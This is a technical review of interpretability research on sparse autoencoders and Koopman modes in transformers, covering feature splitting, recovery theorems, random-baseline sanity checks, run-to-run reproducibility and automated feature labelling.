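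Later layers may use the two signals separately. An attention head might use only the first coordinate to compute its attention pattern, while a neuron two layers later uses only the second to detect the past tense. Removing the merged feature would disrupt both computations, and a researcher might describe the two roles as one.

More data of the same kind wouldn't separate the two signals, because the activations all lie on one line and each point $(a,a)$ can be split into two parts in many ways, such as $(0.7a,\,0.2a)$ and $(0.3a,\,0.8a)$. Only the weights of the components that read the stream, or an experiment that changes one coordinate without the other, could separate them.

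An SAE has a better chance of separating two features if they sometimes appear apart. In a toy experiment in *Feature Hedging* (2025), one feature was active 20% of the time when another was active and 10% of the time otherwise. An SAE with too few entries mixed the two features when the sparsity penalty was low but learned them correctly when it was high. An SAE with an entry for every feature learned them correctly despite the correlation.

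However, extra entries can also cause problems. With room for three features, keeping both original features and adding a merged one for tokens where both signals are present gives the lowest penalty. The original features are then inactive on those tokens, even though the model has both signals there.

### Why general features split or develop gaps

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) traces feature splitting and feature absorption to the same cause. It studies the optimal solution to the L1 dictionary problem, without the errors that a real encoder adds.

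One of his examples is a hierarchy in which "labrador" is active only when "dog" is. If the two directions are perpendicular and both strengths are 1, a labrador token has the activation $(1,1)$ and any other dog token has $(1,0)$. With one feature for each concept, a labrador token has a total strength of 2.

Now tilt the labrador feature towards the dog direction by an angle $t$. The labrador token needs less of the dog feature, and its total strength becomes

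$$\frac{1}{\cos t}+1-\tan t$$

A tilt of 10 degrees reduces the total from 2 to about 1.84. A tilt of 45 degrees reduces it to about 1.41, and the dog feature is no longer active on labradors. The dog feature activates on other dogs as before, so nothing counteracts the tilt. If the labrador direction sometimes appeared without the dog direction, the tilted feature would reconstruct those tokens badly, and this error would counteract the tilt.

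Dorrell turns this into a test that any optimal dictionary must pass. For two features with strengths $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, each zero on some tokens, let $\theta$ be the angle between their directions and $\mu_2$ the average of $\alpha_2$. Among tokens where feature 1 is inactive, $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the smallest and largest values of

$$\frac{\alpha_2}{\mu_2}-1$$

and the same must hold with the features swapped. If feature 1 is "dog", the labrador strength is always zero when feature 1 is inactive, so the only value is $-1$. This requires $\cos\theta=1$, which means that the two directions are identical. The features that always appeared together fail in the same way. By contrast, if two features are independent and each is active with strength 1 on a tenth of tokens, the values run from $-1$ to 9 and every angle passes.

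Features for mutually exclusive categories pass the test whatever the angle between their directions, provided each is inactive on at least half the tokens. Splitting produces such categories, for example one feature per dog breed. Absorption does too, because the remaining "dog" feature then covers only dogs whose breed has no feature of its own. Splitting is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks a general concept of dogs, because the method would split that concept even if the model had it.

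The theory also predicts distortions in the features a dictionary does recover. If the dictionary has no labrador feature, the dog feature's direction must tilt to account for labradors, so it depends partly on which other features the dictionary contains. And because feature strengths can't be negative, a single quantity that is active on more than half the tokens becomes two features with opposite directions, even though the model may use it as one signed number.

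Widening a dictionary doesn't make its features converge to a final set. Whenever two features with different directions are active together, a new feature pointing in the direction of the activation could reconstruct it with less total strength. With unlimited width, an optimal solution is to give each activation its own feature, the extreme case that Gao and colleagues described.

To check this on real features, Dorrell tested about 14 million pairs from an SAE for the residual stream of GPT-2 small. No pair violated the condition on the kind of web text used in training, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One feature for French loan words in English text was active so widely in French that it became the general member of a hierarchy. The features are thus fitted to the text as well as to the model, and a role assigned on one kind of text may not hold on another.

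These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary, and Dorrell tested them on pairs and small samples of features. They also don't account for the effects of particular encoders.

### Treating depth as time

So far the theory has used activations from one layer at a time. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, a preprint from August 2026, also use the change from each layer to the next. They follow the stream at one token position and treat depth as time. If $u_\ell$ is what the attention heads write, the layer update becomes

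$$h_{\ell+1}=h_\ell+u_\ell+\mathrm{MLP}_{\ell+1}(h_\ell+u_\ell)$$

They treat $u_\ell$ as an external input because it carries information from other token positions. The rest is a rule for turning one state into the next.

That rule is nonlinear, but a nonlinear rule can become linear if we track functions of the state instead of the state itself. Suppose a layer squares a positive number $x$. Since $\log x^2=2\log x$, the same layer simply doubles the logarithm. The Koopman operator, a standard tool for studying systems that change over time, applies this idea to all functions of the state. It takes a function $\psi$ and returns a new function, which gives the value $\psi$ will have after the next step:

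$$(\mathcal K\psi)(h,u)=\psi(\text{next state from } h \text{ and } u)$$

The operator is linear even when the layer is not. To make it computable, Dhor and Chen choose a list of $N$ functions, written $\Psi$, and fit matrices $A$ and $B$ so that

$$\Psi(h_{\ell+1})\approx A\,\Psi(h_\ell)+B\,u_\ell$$

The eigenvectors of $A$, called Koopman modes, are patterns that $A$ only multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue. A mode with an eigenvalue of 0.5 halves at each step, one with an eigenvalue near 1 stays almost unchanged, and one with an eigenvalue of 1.2 grows. A pair of complex eigenvalues describes a pattern that rotates.

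The eigenvalues are useful as a fingerprint because they don't depend on coordinates. If two researchers mix the functions in $\Psi$ differently, they get different matrices with the same eigenvalues. The eigenvalues do depend on which functions the list can express, so they characterize the model and the chosen list together. Dhor and Chen fit a separate $A$ at each layer because a single matrix for all layers predicted the next state less accurately.

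### What the recovery theorem guarantees

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- Closure: applying the layer to any function in the list gives a combination of functions in the list.
- Variety: the attention outputs vary in every direction.
- Separation: every pair of eigenvalues differs by at least some amount $\Delta$.

It also requires that the functions aren't redundant, that extreme values are rare, that the functions are uncorrelated with the attention outputs, and that $A$ has a full set of eigenvectors. With enough samples $M$, the estimated eigenvalues $\hat\lambda_k$ can then be paired with the true ones $\lambda_k$ so that, with probability at least $1-p$,

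$$\max_k|\hat\lambda_k-\lambda_k|\le C\sqrt{\frac{N+\log(1/p)}{M}}$$

The constant $C$ is larger when the functions are nearly redundant or the eigenvectors are nearly parallel. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. Dhor and Chen prove that no method can improve on this rate.

The modes are harder to recover than the eigenvalues, because their error bound is also divided by $\Delta$. If two eigenvalues are almost equal, a tiny error in $A$ can change the corresponding modes completely. For the eigenvalues alone, Dhor and Chen can drop the separation assumption by multiplying the bound by $2N-1$. On GPT-2 small, dropping it reduces the estimated number of samples needed from $6.4\times10^{16}$ to $1.0\times10^7$. Claims about a mode's computational role depend on recovering the mode itself, so the weaker guarantee applies to them.

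Closure is the assumption most likely to fail. If the list is only approximately closed, the estimate has a bias that more samples don't remove. The standard SAE loss doesn't enforce closure, and Dhor and Chen conclude that differences between SAE runs follow from the objective. Their conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports, because the theorem gives conditions that guarantee recovery but doesn't show that recovery is impossible without them. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* proves recovery for SAE features under different conditions.

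### High variance and transport across depth

Koopman modes are eigenvectors of a matrix, so unlike principal components, they need not be perpendicular. A second theorem shows that if the eigenvalues are all different and the modes aren't perpendicular, at least one principal component differs from every mode.

A small example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose each layer multiplies the first coordinate by 0.9, halves the second, and adds the old second coordinate to the first:

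$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&1\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The modes are $(1,0)$ and $(1,-0.4)$, which are about 22 degrees apart. If random inputs of equal size arrive in both coordinates at every layer, the largest principal component lies about 3 degrees from $(1,0)$. The other principal component is about 65 degrees from the nearest mode. At the next layer, part of a signal along that component moves into the first coordinate, so the signal changes direction rather than only growing or shrinking.

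A direction can therefore explain much of the variance at one layer without passing intact to the next. The fitted matrices for all three main models in the preprint had modes that were far from perpendicular. However, the theorem applies to a stable linear system with random inputs, and it shows only that the two sets of directions differ. It gives no reason to expect Koopman modes to have clearer computational roles.

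### Tests on three models

Dhor and Chen tested GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base on text from Wikipedia. The true eigenvalues are unknown, so they split the samples into two halves from different documents and measured how much the estimates differed. According to the theorem, 100 times as much data should cut this difference by a factor of 10. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the largest difference fell at about this rate, but the median difference fell more slowly. On GPT-2 small, at the measured rate, 100 times as much data would cut the difference by a factor of only about 3.7. Comparing the halves also can't detect a bias that both share.

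Better evidence that the eigenvalues can track something real comes from the length of the residual stream, which grows with depth. After adding the logarithm of this length to the list of functions, Dhor and Chen compared the largest growing eigenvalue with the growth they measured directly:

| Model | Eigenvalue | Measured growth per layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.137 | 1.111 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.107 | 1.077 |
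| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.291 | 1.326 |

The match is close on all three models, though overall growth is a much simpler property than the job of a single mode.

To test for computational roles, Dhor and Chen used indirect object identification, which earlier researchers had traced to particular attention heads in GPT-2 small. For example, after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". They measured the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. At layer 9, removing the eight Koopman modes with the largest estimated contributions reduced this difference by 25%. Removing eight principal components reduced it by 60%, and removing random directions never reduced it by more than 7%.

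The modes carry information that matters for the task, but principal components predict the effect of removal better. Part of their advantage may come from size, since no other eight directions contain more of the activation's variance, and a comparison with random directions doesn't control for this.

The modes also matched the known heads poorly. Even 96 of the 128 modes scored only 0.260 when compared with the directions written by the heads that copy the name, against 0.125 for random directions and a target of 0.8. When Dhor and Chen repeated the analysis on new samples and again picked the 16 modes that contributed most, the two sets had a median agreement of only 0.290. A researcher could therefore recover similar eigenvalues twice and still assign the task to different modes.

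If Koopman modes describe transport across depth, they should predict distant layers better than principal components do. Dhor and Chen used a few directions at an earlier layer to predict a later state. On a scale where 0 is the best possible prediction and 1 is the result from random directions, principal components scored 0.48 lower than Koopman modes at a distance of one layer and 0.12 lower at nine. The lead of principal components shrank but never reversed, so the test doesn't show that Koopman modes are better, even for transport.

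The fingerprint was also too sensitive. Dhor and Chen proposed calling two models distinct if their eigenvalues differ by more than those computed from two halves of one model's data. As a control, they compared copies of Pythia-160M that differed only in their random starting weights. Every pair of copies counted as distinct under this rule, as did every pair of models from different families. Dhor and Chen suspect that fitting the functions separately to each model adds differences. Copies still tended to be closer to each other than to other models, so the distances carry some information even though the cut-off fails.

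Dhor and Chen also trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with an added penalty for violating closure. For TopK SAEs, the penalty made the fingerprint more reproducible, reducing the disagreement between eigenvalues from the two halves by 41%. But reconstruction got worse, and features from different seeds agreed less than before.

### What the assumptions leave out

The treatment of attention is the least secure part of the framework. Attention heads compute their outputs partly from the state that Dhor and Chen are modelling, so these outputs aren't really external to it. When Dhor and Chen removed the part of the attention output that the state could predict, the eigenvalues changed by 5 to 9 times the disagreement between the two halves. Keeping that part and removing it are both reasonable, but they give different fingerprints for the same model. Neither version explains what determines which information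 the heads move between positions, which is central to a task like copying a name. Dhor and Chen also derive formulas for the downstream effects of interventions, but they haven't compared the predicted effects with measured ones.

*Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (2026) fits a separate Koopman operator at each layer to predict when training will become unstable. Kayal and Dashti's *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) is more relevant to the claim that different tasks use different mechanisms. They fit one linear map across all layers for each of 57 exam subjects and use that map's 50 largest modes as the subject's fingerprint. In Qwen2.5-3B, the subject with the most similar fingerprint belonged to the same broad category 72% of the time, compared with about 24% by chance. Fingerprints from two halves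 of a subject's questions matched about 97% of the time.

Much of the map's accuracy comes from the stream changing little between layers. Its average error on five subjects was 0.190, compared with 0.245 for predicting no change. Kayal and Dashti rank modes by how much each mode contributes to rebuilding the activations. Physics and law questions could therefore have different fingerprints because their activations point in different directions, even if the same components process both.

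## Tests with known answers and random controls

The recovery theorems rest on assumptions about how activations are built, which nobody can check directly on a real language model. Researchers can instead train SAEs on artificial data, where they know the right answer. They can also set up a control with little to find and see whether the usual measures of success fall.

### Planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, each of which counted as one true feature. Each activation was the sum of its active features, which numbered 20 on average and had strengths near 1. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, each with 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active features, matching the artificial data.

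They scored the SAEs on explained variance and recovery. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that an SAE reconstructs. Recovery depends on the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest direction in the SAE's dictionary. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK direction. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

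In a more realistic version of the test, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAEs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. In this test, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of the features.

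TopK's success in the equal-frequency test shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, even though the other three SAEs failed. Any 100 random directions in 100 dimensions are linearly independent, so the spark is 101 and every sparse code with up to 50 active features is also unique in principle. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active features allows fewer alternative solutions.

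The comparison was repeated on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark whose artificial features are correlated. With 20 active features, TopK's average best similarity was 0.64 and BatchTopK's was 0.32, although BatchTopK still explained 80% of the variance.

Nobody knows how many features a language model's residual stream contains, or whether their directions are as evenly spread as these, so the 7–9% figure is not an estimate of what share of real features SAEs find.

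### SAEs with random parts

Real activations come with no list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that could learn only part of what an SAE normally learns. If a measure reflects what an SAE has learned about the model, these versions should score much lower. They built three:

- Frozen decoder: each feature keeps a random direction throughout training. The encoder still learns when to activate it.
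- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above, which allows a tilt of about 37 degrees. After every training step, the procedure pulls back any direction that has moved further.
- Frozen encoder: each feature responds to a random pattern in the activation. The SAE learns only the threshold for activating the feature and the direction that the feature adds.

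They trained these on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and used three tests besides reconstruction. To test interpretability, one language model describes a feature from the examples that activate it most strongly, and another uses the description to guess which of 100 new passages activate the feature. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and trains a classifier on it. Causal editing copies some feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model places Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language.

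In the main comparison, the best baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for the trained SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. However, these scores come from different baselines, as the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
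| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The near-ties imply that a good score on one of these tests is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. In sparse probing, for example, there are 73,728 features to choose from in each SAE, so a few will separate positive from negative reviews by luck.

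A trained SAE's features may still be better than random directions, partly because the soft-frozen baseline is far from random. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's residual stream, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given concept. The 37-degree tilt that the baseline allows can raise this to 0.6, and the encoder's training is unconstrained. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given concept has almost no chance of lying within 37 degrees of any starting direction, but a feature can carry much of a concept without pointing that closely at it. Their stronger evidence is that when they required each feature to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

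Across models, layers and two SAE designs, trained SAEs were also significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per SAE, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good. A small difference in accuracy can also mean many fewer errors. At layer 19 of Gemma, classifiers using five features from a trained BatchTopK SAE were wrong 10% of the time, compared with 17% for the best baseline.

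Some of the ties on causal editing arose because an edit that does nothing still gets credit for leaving other facts alone. On Llama 3 8B, one JumpReLU baseline explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, so its training had evidently failed. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE, so scores on this model had little room to differ. The tie at layer 12 of Gemma is more informative because the scores there varied much more.

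Korznikov and colleagues themselves present the result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and not as a verdict on SAEs.

### SAEs on untrained transformers

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The randomised models contain no learned information about grammar or the world, but SAEs trained on them often got interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those for the trained models. The gap was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed as size increased.

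Heap and colleagues also tried a control in which each token got a new random embedding every time it appeared. Interpretability scores then dropped to near chance, which suggests that they depend on tokens having consistent embeddings.

They offer a possible explanation. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse combination of feature directions, $x=Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ contains the strengths. A random weight matrix $W$ turns this into

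$$Wx=(WD)z$$

The sparse strengths are unchanged even though the directions are different, so an SAE can still find them. If one entry of $z$ stands for the word "bank", the SAE may learn a feature for "bank", and the description "the word bank" will predict its activations perfectly. The high score then reflects the input text, not anything the model learned to do with it. A toy experiment also suggested that random networks can make their inputs sparser, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

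One simple measure, the range of tokens a feature responds to, did separate the trained models from the randomised ones. In trained models this range was wider in later layers, while in randomised models features stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. Trained models therefore seem to yield more abstract features, a difference that an average interpretability score doesn't capture. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models.

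### Do separate training runs agree?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximise overall similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder directions and between the two decoder directions.

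Two runs of an SAE with 32,768 features on an MLP block of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. Two runs with 131,072 features on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Among nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no match in any other run. Runs with larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features. Runs with an L1 penalty shared a larger fraction than TopK runs, which may explain why *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* had earlier reported that its training was robust across two seeds.

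Some unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. A clear label therefore doesn't guarantee that a second run would find the feature.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They matched features across runs by decoder direction alone and counted how often each one reappeared. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% did so in at most 5%. Agreement was higher than Paulo and Belrose found, but the dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule was looser. Longer training didn't remove the unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

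The unstable features matter less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for their lower activity, and still did less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction. Unstable features were also more superficial, with the word "substring" appearing in 39% of their automatic descriptions, against 11% for stable features. However, good performance doesn't by itself make a dictionary repeatable (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders: Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility*, 2026).

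Different runs placed the unstable features in much the same region of activation space, so these features were not pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues used an artificial example to show how this can happen. They planted 100 features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. Across runs, the other 80 features reappeared almost every time, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each run found the plane but divided it differently. When this happens in a real model, any role probably belongs to the plane as a whole, as with the circles for days and months, and a researcher who studies one feature from one run is studying an arbitrary part of it. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

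Agreement between runs also distinguishes a trained model from a randomly initialised one, which interpretability scores fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of features that were stable across runs fell sharply, but descriptions of the features could still score well.

This bears on Korznikov and colleagues' suggested explanation for their near-ties, that SAEs may get most of their performance from small adjustments to random directions. They noticed that after 5% of training, a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its directions had hardly moved. If finished SAEs were like this, separate runs would hardly ever agree, because random starting directions are almost perpendicular to each other. If two runs each tilted a direction by 37 degrees towards the same true feature, the resulting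 directions would have a cosine similarity of only about $0.6\times0.6=0.36$. To reach the matching threshold of 0.7, each would have to tilt by about 57 degrees.

More than half of the GPT-2 features matched in nearly every run, so those features must have moved far from where they started. The frozen and soft-frozen decoders would very likely fail this test, though Gerasimov and colleagues did not run it on them. The hypothesis could still hold for part of a larger dictionary, since agreement falls as dictionaries grow and Korznikov and colleagues used 4.5 times as many features on Gemma.

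### Dictionaries of different sizes

A researcher also has to choose how many features an SAE has. If there were one correct list of features, a large enough SAE might find it, and smaller ones would find part of it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature splits into simpler ones).

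SAE stitching tests completeness by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a feature improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, that feature contains information the smaller SAE lacked. If reconstruction gets worse, the added feature duplicates information the smaller SAE already had. In that case, the larger SAE's feature can replace the similar features in the smaller one.

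Trying every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted features by similarity. In GPT-2 Small, they found that features whose closest counterpart had a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to improve reconstruction, and they called these features novel. An SAE with 1,536 features had 657 novel features compared with an SAE half its size. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE had no such feature, and its average squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29 on text where that feature was active in the larger SAE. The larger SAE's error rose by half as much.

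Leask and colleagues found novel features at each step as they increased the dictionary size from 768 to 12,288 features. This is good evidence that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. The largest dictionary may also be incomplete, and the model may never use some of the features that improve reconstruction.

One way to test whether an SAE's features are atomic is to train a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on their directions. The meta-SAE is trained to rebuild each direction from a few simpler ones. In one experiment, a meta-SAE with 2,304 entries described an SAE with 49,152 features, using about four entries for each feature. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature from five options 73% of the time,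 compared with 20% by chance.

The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Many features in large dictionaries therefore seem to be combinations of simpler ones, which the sparsity penalty would encourage. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so the parts leave out much of what distinguishes each feature.

A direction that can be split into parts may still have a single computational role. Suppose the model stores Einstein along a direction that overlaps with "scientist", so that any component that reads "scientist" also responds to him. A later component might still retrieve "relativity" only for Einstein. The model would then be using the direction as a unit, even though it can be split. The meta-SAE analyzes only the directions, so it can't show whether the model does this.

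### Models whose variables are known

Board games fall between artificial data and ordinary language. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used small transformers that predict the next move in chess or Othello from a list of earlier moves. The list doesn't include the board position, so a model has to infer it from the moves. The chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear classifiers can recover the positions of the pieces from its activations.

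Researchers can list properties that a good dictionary should capture. For chess, Karvonen and colleagues used every combination of the 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, plus a set of strategic properties. To measure coverage, they find the feature that best detects each property and average these features' scores. To measure board reconstruction, they take features that are right at least 95% of the time about some property in 1,000 games and use them to predict the board in 1,000 new games.

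They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game. Some features closely matched expected properties, such as a knight on f3 or a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. Many others reflected only the surface of the text, such as the presence of a certain token. Heap and colleagues note that SAEs extracted considerably more structure from a trained chess model than from one with random weights. Interpretability scores on language models often fail this control. They suspect that language makes the control harder to pass because linguistic concepts are already sparse in the input, which is less true of a concept like a knight fork.

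This is some of the best evidence that SAEs can recover variables that a model has computed. But both measures test only how well features detect properties of the board. A feature could track the knight on f3 perfectly even if the model chose its moves using another copy of that information. The measures also cover only the properties that the researchers listed, so a dictionary could score lower for finding a variable that the model uses but chess players don't.

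Transformers compiled from programs would allow a stricter test. A compiler sets the weights so that the transformer runs a chosen program, so researchers know every variable, where the model stores it and which component reads it. They could then check how the model uses a feature as well as how accurately the feature matches a variable. But a compiler can give each variable its own dimensions, and a model built this way has no superposition, so an SAE that succeeds on it may still fail on a trained model.

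### Replies to these results

Some researchers respond by improving the SAE design. The planted-feature test supports this approach, since TopK succeeded where three other designs failed. Korznikov and colleagues discount this success because partly random TopK SAEs scored nearly as well as trained ones on real activations. Their inference is weak, because a near-tie can't show that TopK failed to recover the real features if the standard tests can't distinguish a good dictionary from a partly random one.

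However, SAE designs with more stable features can explain less of the variance. In the comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features but explained 83% of the variance at about 60 active features, whereas TopK SAEs had 10% unstable features and explained 89%. JumpReLU SAEs came close to matching the better result on both measures, with 3% unstable features and 88% of the variance explained. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from many runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and trained briefly starting from those features. The resulting SAEs were more stable than ordinary ones and explained nearly as much variance, but this method requires training several SAEs to get one.

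Others give up the idea of a single correct dictionary. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as a useful way to divide up activation space, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as tools. A feature that reliably detects legal language is useful for searching text even if retraining the SAE would shift the feature's boundary. But this usefulness doesn't show that the feature is a working part of the model, and anyone who claims that it is should at least show that the result holds across seeds and dictionary sizes.

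A third response is to replace the measures. Korznikov and colleagues propose that anyone who introduces a new SAE design should train all three frozen baselines on the same data, run them through the same tests, repeat with several seeds and report the gap on each test separately. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object that researchers have accumulated measures without first deciding what a dictionary is for. They derive five requirements from the goal of explaining a model in units people can understand: no two features should be duplicates, the dictionary should cover every concept, each feature should stand for one concept, no feature should be permanently inactive, and few features should be active on any one input.

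They also criticise the usual practice of averaging interpretability over all features equally. They define a feature's dominance as its share of the total feature strength on an input:

$$\rho_i=\frac{|\alpha_i|}{\sum_j|\alpha_j|}$$

When a score is averaged equally over a dictionary of 16,000 features, any ten features carry less than 0.1% of the weight. Yet across the SAEs that Zhang and Wang examined, the ten most frequently active features accounted for a median of 7.8% of the total strength, and in some SAEs for more than 30%. The dominant features were also less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. An SAE can therefore have a high average interpretability score because of thousands of rarely used features, even if the features that contribute most to the reconstruction are hard to interpret.

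Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as those that contribute most to the model's computation, but dominance measures only a feature's share of the SAE's code, and a feature with a large share may have little effect on the output. They acknowledge that even a dictionary that met all five requirements might not support causal claims, because such claims also depend on whether and how later layers use its features.

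## Describing, clustering and mapping modes by when they are active

Researchers usually find out what a feature responds to by having a person or a language model read the texts that activate it most and write a label such as "legal language". They can also group features that are active on similar texts and label each group to make a kind of map. Both methods rely on records of when features are active.

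### How a feature gets its label

For the interpretability scores in the previous section, one language model writes the label and another tests it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues credit this method to Bills and colleagues, who proposed it for neurons in 2023.

Cunningham and colleagues applied it to SAE features. They took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, recorded the feature's strength on every token, and rescaled the strengths to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They gave GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest strengths, along with the numbers, and it wrote a description of the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the numbers for ten other fragments, five strongly activating and five random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. Ten random fragments would not have worked, because only the most common features are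 likely to activate strongly in 640 tokens of ordinary text.

Later researchers often replace the numbers with yes-or-no questions. *Group-SAE* (2024) describes two such tests. In detection, which Korznikov and colleagues used, the scoring model predicts which whole passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

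*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a label can pass fuzzing and fail detection. Suppose a feature is active on the word "the", but only in contracts, and its label is "the word 'the'". The label looks right in fuzzing because the correct marks all fall on "the". It fails in detection because nearly every passage contains "the", so the label doesn't help the scoring model find the contracts.

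The same paper describes a score that requires no questions. For a passage $x$, a label $z$ and a fixed dummy label $\tilde z$, the label's information value is

$$\log p(x\mid z)-\log p(x\mid\tilde z)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives the passage after reading the label. A good label should raise the probability of activating passages more than that of other passages.

### What a high score can hide

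A feature's strongest activations may not be typical. A feature could respond strongly to court rulings and weakly to any formal prose, and a label based on its top examples would mention only the rulings. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) therefore gave the labelling model 40 examples, four from each of ten bands of activation strength. Labels for transcoder features remained more accurate than those for SAE features in the weaker bands.

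A label's score also depends on the examples used to test it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested each label on the sequences that the labelling model had used to write it, so their scores measure how well a label summarises those sequences. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter protocol. The test passages come from different articles, two language models test each other's labels, and some passages activate a feature with a similar direction but not the labelled feature itself. These passages are useful because random ones are often too easy. A label such as "legal language" can distinguish contracts from random web pages even if the feature is active only on leases.

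A feature may also fail to activate on new text that resembles the text it is known to respond to. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested for this by having a language model write new passages with the same properties as a feature's activating examples, without using the label, and checking whether the feature activated on them. Eight features had label scores above 0.9 but a sensitivity of zero. For three of them, the zero may be due to the new passages, which began immediately with the text that was supposed to activate the feature. Other features had low label scores but responded reliably to new passages. These tended to look interpretable on inspection, so a low label score doesn't prove that a feature is meaningless.

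Finally, the test data can reveal the answer without the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. In 91.3% of the activating examples, the software had cropped the passage so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. The language models may not have used this shortcut, but a good score on such data doesn't require a good label. One safeguard is to shuffle the labels among the features. In a separate test on 49 features, one scorer's correlation with the true activations fell from 0.331 to 0.013 after shuffling, so it must have been using the labels.

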